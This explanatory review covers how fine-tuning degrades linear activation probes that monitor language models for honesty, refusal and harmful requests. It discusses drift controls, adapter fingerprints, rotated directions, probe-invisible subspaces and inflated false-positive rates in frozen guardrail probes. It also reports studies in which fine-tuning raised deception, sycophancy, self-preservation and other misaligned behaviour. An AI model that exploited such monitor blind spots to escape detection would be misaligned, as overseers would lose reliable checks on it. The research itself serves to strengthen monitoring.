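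The average over other runs may predict better because those runs are more like the target run: their answers all express some attitude strongly, which neutral answers don't. The average also covers more runs than the three neutral ones, so it is less noisy. But some of the traits are related, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, so the average reflects the content of the training data as well as generic change. A developer who used it as a control could mistake some targeted change for generic change.

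The average change in Qwen3.5-9B pointed toward its base model. Across the 24 traits, it correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat models. Some of this is inevitable, because a trait that starts near the end of the scale can only move toward the middle, but the correlation was still 0.72 after the researchers controlled for starting level. For neutral training it was 0.43. One interpretation the paper offers is that arbitrary fine-tuning undoes some of the character a model acquired in chat training.

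Hunter and colleagues also measured activations in an earlier version of the experiment, using 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base. They averaged each copy's activation shift over 50 neutral prompts at layer 31. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine, between 0.09 and 0.84, even when the two traits were behavioural opposites. A shared axis accounted for 52% of the length of the shifts, or roughly a quarter of their squared length. Averaging the shifts from several unrelated runs should therefore give a reasonable estimate of the direction of generic drift, but it would leave most of the shift in any one run unexplained.

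### The fingerprint of an adapter

Any two adapters change a model's activations differently enough for a linear probe to tell them apart, even if their training data don't differ in any relevant way. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, calls this the LoRA fingerprint.

The study used five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and another on plausible but incorrect answers, then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's. The probe's AUC reached 1.000 within the first three layers in four of the models and peaked at 0.9997 in the fifth, Pythia-1.4B.

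The best AUC in the untouched models was between 0.72 and 0.84. Each of these comparisons involved only one model, so the probe must have relied on textual differences between the correct and incorrect answers. The rest of the improvement could come from dishonesty, from the different adapters in the honest and dishonest copies, or from both.

As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more adapters for each model on random subsets of data unrelated to the honest/dishonest distinction. A probe could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onward in all five architectures. We should therefore expect an AUC near 1 between any two adapters, including an honest and a dishonest one.

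A constant offset makes this almost inevitable. Suppose two adapters add the constant vectors $c_A$ and $c_B$ to every activation, so that the two sets of activations are $c_A - c_B$ apart. Suppose also that activations follow a normal distribution and vary independently along $n$ directions, with standard deviation $\sigma_i$ along direction $i$, where the offset between the adapters is $\delta_i$. The best linear probe then achieves

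$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the offset is only 0.05 standard deviations along each of 4,096 directions, a probe that used one of them would have an AUC of 0.51, barely above chance. Combining all of them gives $D = 0.05 \times 64 = 3.2$ and an AUC of 0.99. A probe fitted on limited data won't find the best combination exactly. But real activations vary very little along many directions, and even a tiny offset stands out along those.

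An AUC can be near-perfect even when the shift in activations is negligible. The mean activations of the honest and dishonest copies of Llama 3.1 8B were only about 0.05 apart in layer 1, yet the AUC was 1.000. When Zolfaghari added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the dishonest class, the AUC fell to 0.61 in Llama's early layers but stayed at 1.0 in its late layers.

### Duplicates in the test data

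The fingerprint results were at first suspiciously close to 1, and Zolfaghari found a leak between the training and test data. The study averages activations over all the tokens of a text, and short or formulaic answers can produce identical average vectors. Ordinary cross-validation randomly splits the examples into a part for fitting the probe and a part for testing it. Identical vectors can end up in both parts, so the probe can classify test examples correctly just because it was fitted on copies of them.

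Zolfaghari confirmed the problem by searching for vectors that matched bit for bit, then kept all near-duplicates in the same part. The AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 was measured after this correction, so duplicates don't explain the fingerprint. In a separate check, keeping all examples from the same question together lowered the honesty probe's AUC by at most 0.019.

### Does the fingerprint overlap with honesty?

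Zolfaghari compared the fingerprint direction with the direction from the honest to the dishonest copy. The table shows the absolute cosine between them, averaged across layers, and how much removing the fingerprint direction raised the honesty probe's log-loss. Log-loss penalizes a probe for giving low probability to the correct class, so it can rise even if the probe's ranking and AUC stay perfect.

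| Model | Cosine with honesty direction | Rise in log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.038 | 10.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.040 | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.034 | 7.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.048 | 23.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.016 | 3.7% |

The study lists three seeds for Gemma 2 2B, but their fingerprint figures are identical to the last digit, so I count them as one measurement.

These cosines are small, but most are above chance. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, a third of the measured value. Pythia's figure is at chance level for its width of 2,048. A low cosine can still matter if the offset is long. For example, an offset of 20 units with a cosine of 0.04 moves a reading by 0.8. The log-loss figures are harder to interpret without knowing how much removing an arbitrary direction raises the loss.

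Zolfaghari concludes that the fingerprint and the honesty signal are largely, though not entirely, separable. The low cosine between the control pair's fingerprint and the honesty direction can't fully support this, because the honest and dishonest copies have a fingerprint of their own. If each pair of adapters differs along its own direction, the cosine would be low even if the honesty direction were only that pair's fingerprint. A stronger test would be to train several honest and dishonest pairs with different seeds and check whether the same direction recurs.

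Two other results from the study fit either explanation. In four of the models, the honesty probe transferred to MMLU exam questions with an AUC of at least 0.993, but a constant offset would transfer too. On paraphrased TruthfulQA questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which Zolfaghari attributes to the probe's dependence on the original wording. However, the original computing environment had been lost, and the adapters used in the paraphrase test may have been configured differently from the original ones. If the probe came from one pair of adapters and the activations from another, a fingerprint specific to the first pair would also explain the fall.

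The fingerprint is mainly a problem for probes fitted to tell two fine-tuned models apart. A frozen probe is not fitted to the adapters, so the fingerprint affects its reading only to the extent that the offset lies along the trait direction.

### The same prompts with benign completions

Nghiem and colleagues used matched completions to study probe readings in one domain. Domingues and colleagues also used them, but studied behaviour across many domains. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and trained a benign control for each of the 104 combinations. For 12 of the datasets, the control has the same prompts with aligned answers.

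They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 items and left out items from the domain of the training data. If a model misbehaves at a rate of $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, its shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5 because it covers half the remaining distance to 100%. A negative value means the model improved.

| Behaviour | Shift after harmful completions | Shift after benign completions |
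|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Average over all runs | 0.233 | −0.023 |

Since the benign runs barely changed most behaviours, the prompts and subjects of the training data can't explain the harmful runs' results. A loss of capability is also unlikely to explain them, because harmful training lowered scores on capability tests by only 1.4 percentage points on average, while benign training raised them by 0.1.

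The deception result shows that a benign control can make the effect of harmful training look larger than it is. Benign training made the models less deceptive than they had been, perhaps because aligned answers teach honesty as well as omitting dishonesty. The gap between the two runs (0.543) is therefore larger than the harmful run's change from the original model (0.429), and part of the gap comes from the benign training. For the customer-service company, a control trained on exceptionally candid answers would exaggerate the effect of the agents' evasiveness.

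Training on secure code shifted Ministral-3-14B by 0.275, while no other control produced a shift above 0.090. Secure code is also the only control without matched prompts, sharing fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure-code dataset. Domingues and colleagues therefore warn that training on code in general may have caused part of the shift in the harmful run.

The poor match can't be the whole explanation, because the other seven models trained on the same secure code stayed below 0.090. Ministral was also the most susceptible model, with an average shift of 0.565 after harmful training, and it lost 6.7 percentage points of capability. A poor match may matter mostly in models that fine-tuning disturbs easily.

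A near-zero shift in a benign control is informative only if the training was strong enough to produce a shift. Qwen3.8-27B shifted by 0.001 on average even after harmful training. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's unusual architecture limited the effect of LoRA, since the adapter changed attention matrices in only 16 of the 64 layers. A benign control for this model would therefore show a near-zero shift whatever the data contained.

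A probe reading can change even when the behaviour score does not. In the safe runs by Nghiem and colleagues, the readings changed considerably although the models gave almost no misaligned answers. Developers therefore have to run the probe on the control model to estimate generic drift in a reading.

### When benign training changes a trait

Vennemeyer and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the set of ordinary maths problems that Nghiem and colleagues also used. They then measured how often the model chose answers typical of the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy).

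With small and medium amounts of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, ordinary supervised fine-tuning clearly increased the model's agreement with these traits. A benign control stopped at 50,000 tokens would not have shown this increase, even with carefully chosen data.

The training objective mattered as much as the amount of training.

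| Objective | What it adds or changes | Dark Triad traits at large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to reproduce the given answers | Strongest increase |
| Inoculation prompting | Explicitly requests bad behaviour in half of the prompts | Close to supervised fine-tuning |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Trains the model to prefer one answer to another | Clear increase |
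| Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) | Combines supervised training with a preference term | No significant change |
| KL penalty | Penalizes departures from the original model's outputs | No significant change |

The methods differ in more than their objectives. The rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, so those two methods had safety-relevant content that supervised fine-tuning lacked. That content can't be enough to prevent the change, because traits still shifted under DPO. The model trained with ORPO also learned less maths, reaching 60.0% accuracy at 800,000 tokens compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, and a model that learns less may change less. The KL penalty gives the cleaner comparison because it uses the same answers as supervised fine-tuning. Vennemeyer and colleagues present their explanations of these differences as hypotheses.

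Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable, so general safety tests could have missed the change. A run and its control also need the same training objective. If the company trained on its transcripts without a KL penalty but used one for the control, it would underestimate generic drift and attribute the rest of that drift to the transcripts.

Even training on a desirable trait can have undesirable effects. In experiments by Hunter and colleagues, teaching models to be cooperative increased their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and their punitiveness by 0.62, averaged over three models. Training on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. The largest effect of this kind came from teaching models to claim sentience, which raised self-preservation by 1.10. A dataset that looks benign can therefore be a poor control for a probe that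 measures one of these traits.

Developers should give the control model the same behavioural tests as the main model. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a lower honesty reading in the control means that the training recipe made the model less honest or that its representations drifted without affecting its honesty.

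## Whether a frozen probe still separates the classes

Comparing the honesty readings of a fine-tuned model and its control is useful only if the probe still scores honest inputs above dishonest ones in both. A shared shift leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the classes become harder to tell apart only if fine-tuning changes how they differ from each other:

- Rotation: the model still represents the trait as strongly as before, but along a different direction.
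- Shrinkage: the direction is the same, but the gap between the two classes is smaller relative to the scatter within each class.
- Loss: no linear difference between the classes remains.

A frozen probe can give the same poor result whether the difference between the classes' representations has rotated, shrunk or disappeared. Refitting the probe helps only with rotation, since it can't restore a weakened or lost difference.

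### From separation to AUC

Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and with means $m^+$ and $m^-$. The separation is the gap between the means in units of the spread:

$$d' = \frac{m^+ - m^-}{\sigma}$$

The difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative example is also normally distributed, with mean $d'\sigma$. Its variance is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

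$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The same formula, with $\Phi$ again the cumulative normal distribution, gave the AUC for telling two adapters apart.

Suppose the classes form two round clouds with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and that their means differ by a vector $\Delta$ after fine-tuning. A refitted probe can point along $\Delta$, so its separation is $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sigma$. A frozen probe at an angle $\theta$ to $\Delta$ has the same spread but a gap of $\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta$ between the means, so it keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation. For a rotation of 30°, that fraction is about 87%.

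In the earlier example, the mean reading was 8 for the honest class and 2 for the dishonest class. If the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 3, then $d' = 6/3 = 2$ and the AUC is $\Phi(1.41) = 0.92$. The table shows how different changes would affect the AUC.

| Change in the model | Frozen probe's separation | Frozen probe's AUC | Refitted probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
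| Rotation by 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 60° | 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gap halves | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Difference disappears | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A 30° rotation lowers the AUC by only 0.03 here, so a rotation that looks large can have little effect. Halving the gap between the classes affects a frozen probe as much as a 60° rotation does. If the scatter within each class also halved, the AUC wouldn't change.

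### Movement that the probe doesn't read

The angle can also overstate the damage, because a difference vector can rotate without getting shorter along the probe's direction. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the gap of 6 along the honesty direction and adds a gap of 3.46 at right angles to it. The difference vector rotates by 30°, but the gap along the frozen probe is still 6, and the probe's AUC is still 0.92.

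It may still fall short of what a refitted probe could achieve, since a refitted probe can also use the new gap. How far short depends on how much inputs vary along the new direction for other reasons:

- If the spread there is also 3, the refitted probe's separation is 2.31, and the frozen probe keeps 87% of it, as the cosine predicts.
- If the spread is 15, the new gap is almost useless, and the frozen probe keeps 99%.
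- If the spread is 1.5, the new gap is very useful, and the frozen probe keeps only 65%.

The angle is 30° each time, so the cosine prediction is only a reference point for round clouds.

A linear probe's output depends on only one direction in activation space. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, define the "probe-invisible subspace" as the set of directions along which activations can change without changing the output of any probe in a given collection. For a single linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions.

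A probe can fail even when the model behaves exactly as before. Two models can give identical output scores to every input while their final-layer activations differ by a change of coordinates, $h' = Ah + b$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. To keep its scores, a probe with weights $w$ would have to change from $w \cdot h$ to $w \cdot A^{-1}(h' - b)$. A frozen probe doesn't make this correction, so its scores can change. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's coordinates, so it is unlikely to change them completely, but ordinary training doesn't require it to preserve them.

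### Rotation and shrinkage together

Real fine-tuning can both rotate and shorten a direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters in sequence on code completion, German summarization and science questions. They computed a refusal direction before and after, again as a difference of means, but without scaling it to length one. The figures are averages over three task orders.

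| | Cosine with the original direction | Length before | Length after | Gap left along the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 2.89 | 2.08 | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 2.77 | 2.43 | 78% |

The last column multiplies the cosine by the ratio of the lengths. In Mistral, rotation and shrinkage contribute about equally. The AUC also depends on the scatter within each class, so these figures alone don't determine it.

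Along with the shrinkage, Mistral's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 72% before the training to 15% afterwards. But rotation alone is a poor sign of such a drop. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed examples of refusals into the training data, the direction rotated about as far (a cosine of 0.72), but Mistral refused 99% of harmful prompts. When they instead trained the model to match its original output scores on the same examples, the cosine stayed at 0.98.

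*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three models during ordinary instruction fine-tuning. The direction rotated away from its starting point in all three, and the largest shift came early in training.

### Probes that survived distillation

Tsatsos compared rotation with the actual loss of AUC in four base models and two successors of each: the developer's own chat model and a "distilled" reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1. In a preliminary run, the distilled models' activations had average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of the base models, so distillation had changed them considerably. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had barely moved (cosines of at least 0.9998).

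He gave every model the prompts as raw text and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens. To test the probes on unfamiliar prompts, he sorted XSTest into eight groups, each combining safe requests with similarly worded unsafe ones. He trained a probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each group had served once as the test group. He chose the layer using only the seven training groups.

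He also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse unnecessarily. This test used 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, none of which he had used for training.

| Base model (AUC on XSTest) | Successor | Rotation | AUC change on XSTest | AUC change on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
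| | Chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| | Chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| | Chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| | Chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

The largest drop in AUC in the table is 0.015, and most of the changes are gains. The angle has no clear relation to the change in AUC. The angle is largest for Llama's distilled successor, whose frozen probe got slightly worse on one test and better on the other.

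These results make a large loss unlikely but don't rule out a small one. For the distilled models on XSTest, the 95% intervals extend to a loss of 0.045. These intervals are also too narrow, because any two of the eight tests share six of their seven training groups. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer per model family, the changes ranged from −0.019 to +0.027.

### Why 35° cost so little

A probe fitted on the successor always separated the classes better than the base model's probe had on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. This gain offset some of the loss from rotation.

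In Llama's distilled successor, for example, a refitted probe had an AUC of 0.930. Under the cosine prediction, a 35.1° rotation would reduce this to about 0.886 for the frozen probe. The frozen probe had an AUC of 0.908 on the base model, so the predicted fall was only about 0.02, and the actual fall was 0.011.

On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept between 88% and 98% of the refitted probe's separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine predicts. This would make sense if some of the rotation went into directions that the frozen probe doesn't read and that are of little use to a refitted probe. But the evidence is thin, because only one of the eight differences is larger than its margin of error. Among the chat models, two probes kept more than predicted and two kept less. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory.

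Tsatsos also checked whether the safety direction had rotated unusually far. For comparison, he built 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels split the eight prompt groups into two sets of four, covering all 35 ways to do so. The other three labels were whether the prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalized word after the first word, and whether it was longer than the median.

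Distillation rotated these directions by similar amounts. In three families, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group-based directions, and in the fourth it rotated slightly less, with differences of about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of 30° to 35° therefore seems to be a general effect of distillation in these models rather than a change in how they represent harm.

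Tsatsos rescaled the coordinates before measuring these angles. Without rescaling, a few very large coordinates made the cosine range from 0.63 to 0.99 across the eight tests in a single model.

### What the surviving probes were reading

A probe could still separate the classes after fine-tuning because it detects something superficial, such as vocabulary, that any successor model also has to represent. To test this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one used short sequences of characters and reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The probes on the base models scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher, so on this test they were detecting more than the wording.

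The evidence from OR-Bench is weaker. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, with the smallest advantage, about 0.03, in Llama. A stable AUC on OR-Bench may therefore partly reflect stable cues in the wording. The same may be true for honesty probes built from contrasting system prompts.

### Probes that failed after LoRA

Adapters did much more damage in a larger benchmark. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied the probes unchanged after up to twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Three were rank-16 LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on safe behaviour and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same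 adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model, here with safety data.

Duan read the final token of each prompt, in chat format, at six fixed layers. For each combination of model, layer and monitoring task, he trained five probes, each on a different random subset of the examples. A "cell" is one such probe tested after one update, and 2,520 cells were available.

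| Update | Cells | Median AUC change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the adapter is attached. Quantization also changes every weight, but it is designed to preserve the model's outputs, and Duan suggests that this tends to preserve the activations too.

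The evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of cells, because the 720 LoRA cells come from six adapters, three per model, and the QLoRA cells come from two. Duan trained the safety adapter with three seeds and found that the median AUC change differed by at most 0.024 between them, so a single bad training run doesn't explain the result. The LoRA and QLoRA results aren't directly comparable, because the LoRA row averages over three datasets and QLoRA used only one of them.

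### Why some probes failed more often

Duan's four monitoring tasks were detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations (using synthetic examples), personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Results differed widely across the four tasks.

| Task | Median AUC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more, all updates | Fell by 0.05 or more, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
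| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 28–31% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% |

A third of the cells for each task come from quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large falls. The last column excludes those cells. It gives ranges because Duan doesn't report how many of the 16 came from each task.

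Some of the spread comes from the fixed cut-off of 0.05. By the formula for AUC, a probe that starts at 0.993 must lose 35% of its separation to fall by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 must lose only 19%. The tasks with higher starting AUCs also had fewer large falls. Personal information still seems to be a real outlier, because a rough conversion of the medians into separation suggests that its probes kept about 69%, while the other three kinds kept between 88% and 92%.

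Duan offers two possible reasons. Detecting a name or number in otherwise similar text may depend on directions along which activations vary little, so fine-tuning could easily disturb them. Some of the adapters were also trained to handle personal information differently. But the probes for requests the model should refuse stayed fairly stable even after safety training, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily displace the related probe.

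### Rotation rather than loss

To find out whether the information had disappeared, Duan fitted new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. They recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. If a frozen probe's AUC had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a new probe that recovered that share would reach 0.898. This is what we would expect from rotation, and it rules out shrinkage or loss as the main cause in a typical cell. Some cells recovered less, however, and the 42 are a small part of the benchmark. Duan also repaired frozen probes without labels by mapping the new activations back toward the old ones, which implies that the information was still there.

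The damage may be greater for probes on a model's response than for probes on the prompt. In 12 cells, Duan found that AUC fell by 0.082 for response probes and by 0.030 for prompt probes. This matters for traits such as sycophancy, which may be easier to detect in an answer than in the question.

### Two findings side by side

Tsatsos found almost no loss after heavy training, while Duan found frequent losses after training small adapters. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

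| | Tsatsos | Duan |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Distillation or the developer's chat training | Rank-16 LoRA or QLoRA |
| Original model | Base model | Chat model |
| Target | Unsafe requests | Four monitoring tasks |
| Layer | The best one on training data | Six fixed layers, all counted |
| Tokens | Average of the last eight | Final token only |
| Prompt format | Raw text | Chat format |

The studies disagree partly because they probed for different things. For the task of spotting requests to refuse, Duan used XSTest, as Tsatsos did, and the median AUC fell by only 0.005. So both studies found that probes usually still separate the classes on this set of prompts. Their starting AUCs differ (0.993 in Duan's study and 0.88 to 0.93 in Tsatsos's), probably in part because Tsatsos tested on types of prompt that were not in the probe's training data.

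The target can't be the whole explanation, since about half of Duan's fine-tuned cells for harmful requests also had large falls. LoRA alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause such falls either. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* applied Duan's criteria to nine rank-16 LoRA runs on Mistral-7B, with three datasets and three lengths of training. At the layer that had worked best before the update, no run counted as a failure when the researchers averaged over five probes. One individual probe fell by 0.055, in a run whose training data overlapped with the test prompts.

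That study used raw text and averaged over all the tokens of a prompt. It also tested nine updates, mostly to existing chat models, using chat formatting and prompts from WildGuardMix, the source of Duan's harmful requests. No probe failed in those tests, so chat formatting alone is probably not the cause. But the updates were public releases and training stages, not new adapters, and the probes still used the best layer and an average over tokens.

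Layer choice may be part of the reason. In the same study, the AUC at the best layer never changed by more than 0.006 across 18 tests of public model updates, but it fell by up to 0.106 at other layers. Duan counted all six layers equally and found the failures concentrated in particular combinations of layer and task. A developer who picked the best layer might have avoided some of them. But layer choice mattered much less in Tsatsos's models, where the largest drop at any layer was 0.030 with the difference of means as the probe.

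Token position could matter too, though this is speculation. An average over several tokens may smooth out changes that affect only one position, while the final token of a chat-formatted prompt comes just before the answer that fine-tuning trains the model to give. No experiment has varied the update, target, layer, tokens and prompt format one at a time, so nobody knows which explains the gap. A direct test would run the same prompts through Duan's adapters and probe both the token average and the final token, at both the chosen and the fixed layers.

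None of these studies tested honesty or sycophancy probes. The trait probes that Nghiem and colleagues used share several features with Duan's set-up, including LoRA training and activations from the last input token, so Tsatsos's reassuring result may not carry over to them. The customer-service company would need to test its honesty probe on labelled honest and dishonest examples in the adapted model, and fit a new probe on part of that set for comparison. It should also train a text-only classifier on the same examples, because a refitted probe can reach a high AUC by learning differences in wording, even if the model's representation of honesty has become much weaker.

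## Moved zero points and how probes are recalibrated

Fine-tuning can move a frozen probe's zero point even if the probe still ranks inputs correctly. Comparing its readings with a fixed threshold or with readings from before fine-tuning is then misleading. Most recalibration methods remove the average shift, so they can also hide a real change in the trait.

### Adding a constant to every score

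Suppose fine-tuning adds the same number $k$ to every score. The average reading changes by $k$, while the AUC stays the same because $k$ cancels whenever two scores are compared. For a negative example with score $s^-$, the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold $T$ becomes

$$P(s^- + k \ge T) = P(s^- \ge T - k)$$

which is the rate that a threshold of $T - k$ would have given before fine-tuning.

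Suppose the negative scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The false-positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. If every score rises by 0.5, the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and the rate is 3.4%. If the spread also grows by a tenth, the threshold is $1.83 / 1.1 = 1.66$ standard deviations above the mean, and the rate is 4.8%. The table adds a positive class with a mean of 2 and the same spread, and a second threshold that initially gives a false positive rate of 5%.

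| Change in the scores | False positives, 1% threshold | False positives, 5% threshold | Positives detected, 1% threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 5.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| All rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 12.6% | 57% | 0.92 |
| All fall by 0.5 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 20% | 0.92 |
| All rise by 0.5, spread grows by a tenth | 4.8% | 14.9% | 56% | 0.90 |

A rise in the scores causes more false alarms, which people tend to notice. A fall is harder to notice because it reduces false alarms while making the probe miss more of what it should detect. The same rise multiplies the false-positive rate by 3.4 at the strict threshold and by 2.5 at the looser one, but it adds more false alarms at the looser threshold.

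### Eighteen tests on public model updates

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, using 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign examples, and set each threshold to flag at most 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated model and counted the benign prompts that the probe flagged. They tested 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters, including two updates that they tested on two datasets each, for a total of 18 tests.

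The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows seven of the tests.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
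| OLMo-2-7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second stage of chat training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

Each multiplier is an average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, which is why the worst-case multiplier is 17.4 even though the average rates differ by a factor of 15.

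The Mistral updates moved the scores in opposite directions. Turning the base model into a chat model made the probe flag far more prompts, while updating the chat model to its next version made a newly trained probe flag far fewer. The second update halved the detection of harmful prompts. It also changed two attention settings, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

Overall similarity between the models was a poor predictor of how much the probe's errors increased. From Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, similarity (CKA) was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate tripled. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't solve the problem. The network's false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the first nine tests, compared with eight for the linear probe.

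Those first nine tests all involved updates to base models, and they account for eight of the ten large increases. A frozen threshold may be safer to use after updates to existing chat models, but the tests can't establish this because the prompt format changed along with the kind of update.

The change in a probe's false-positive rate after fine-tuning also depends on which tokens the probe reads. The main results average activations over the prompt. When the probes read only the last token of the formatted prompt, the false-positive rate fell by more than half after two updates for which it had doubled or stayed level with averaging. After a third update, it rose less than twofold, compared with nearly sixfold with averaging. This analysis also used newly selected layers, so the choice of token may not explain all of the difference. Still, a shift measured on averaged tokens may not have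 the same direction for trait probes that read the last token.

### The mean and the spread of the scores

A constant shift explains only part of these changes. Shire and Kim tested a model with two quantities, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. It takes each old score $x$ and gives it the new mean and spread:

$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

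The subscript 0 stands for the original model and 1 for the updated one. In the example above, a benign prompt that scored 2.0 would move to $0.5 + 2.0 \times 1.1 = 2.7$ and cross the threshold of 2.33. The modelled false-positive rate is the fraction of rescaled benign scores above the threshold.

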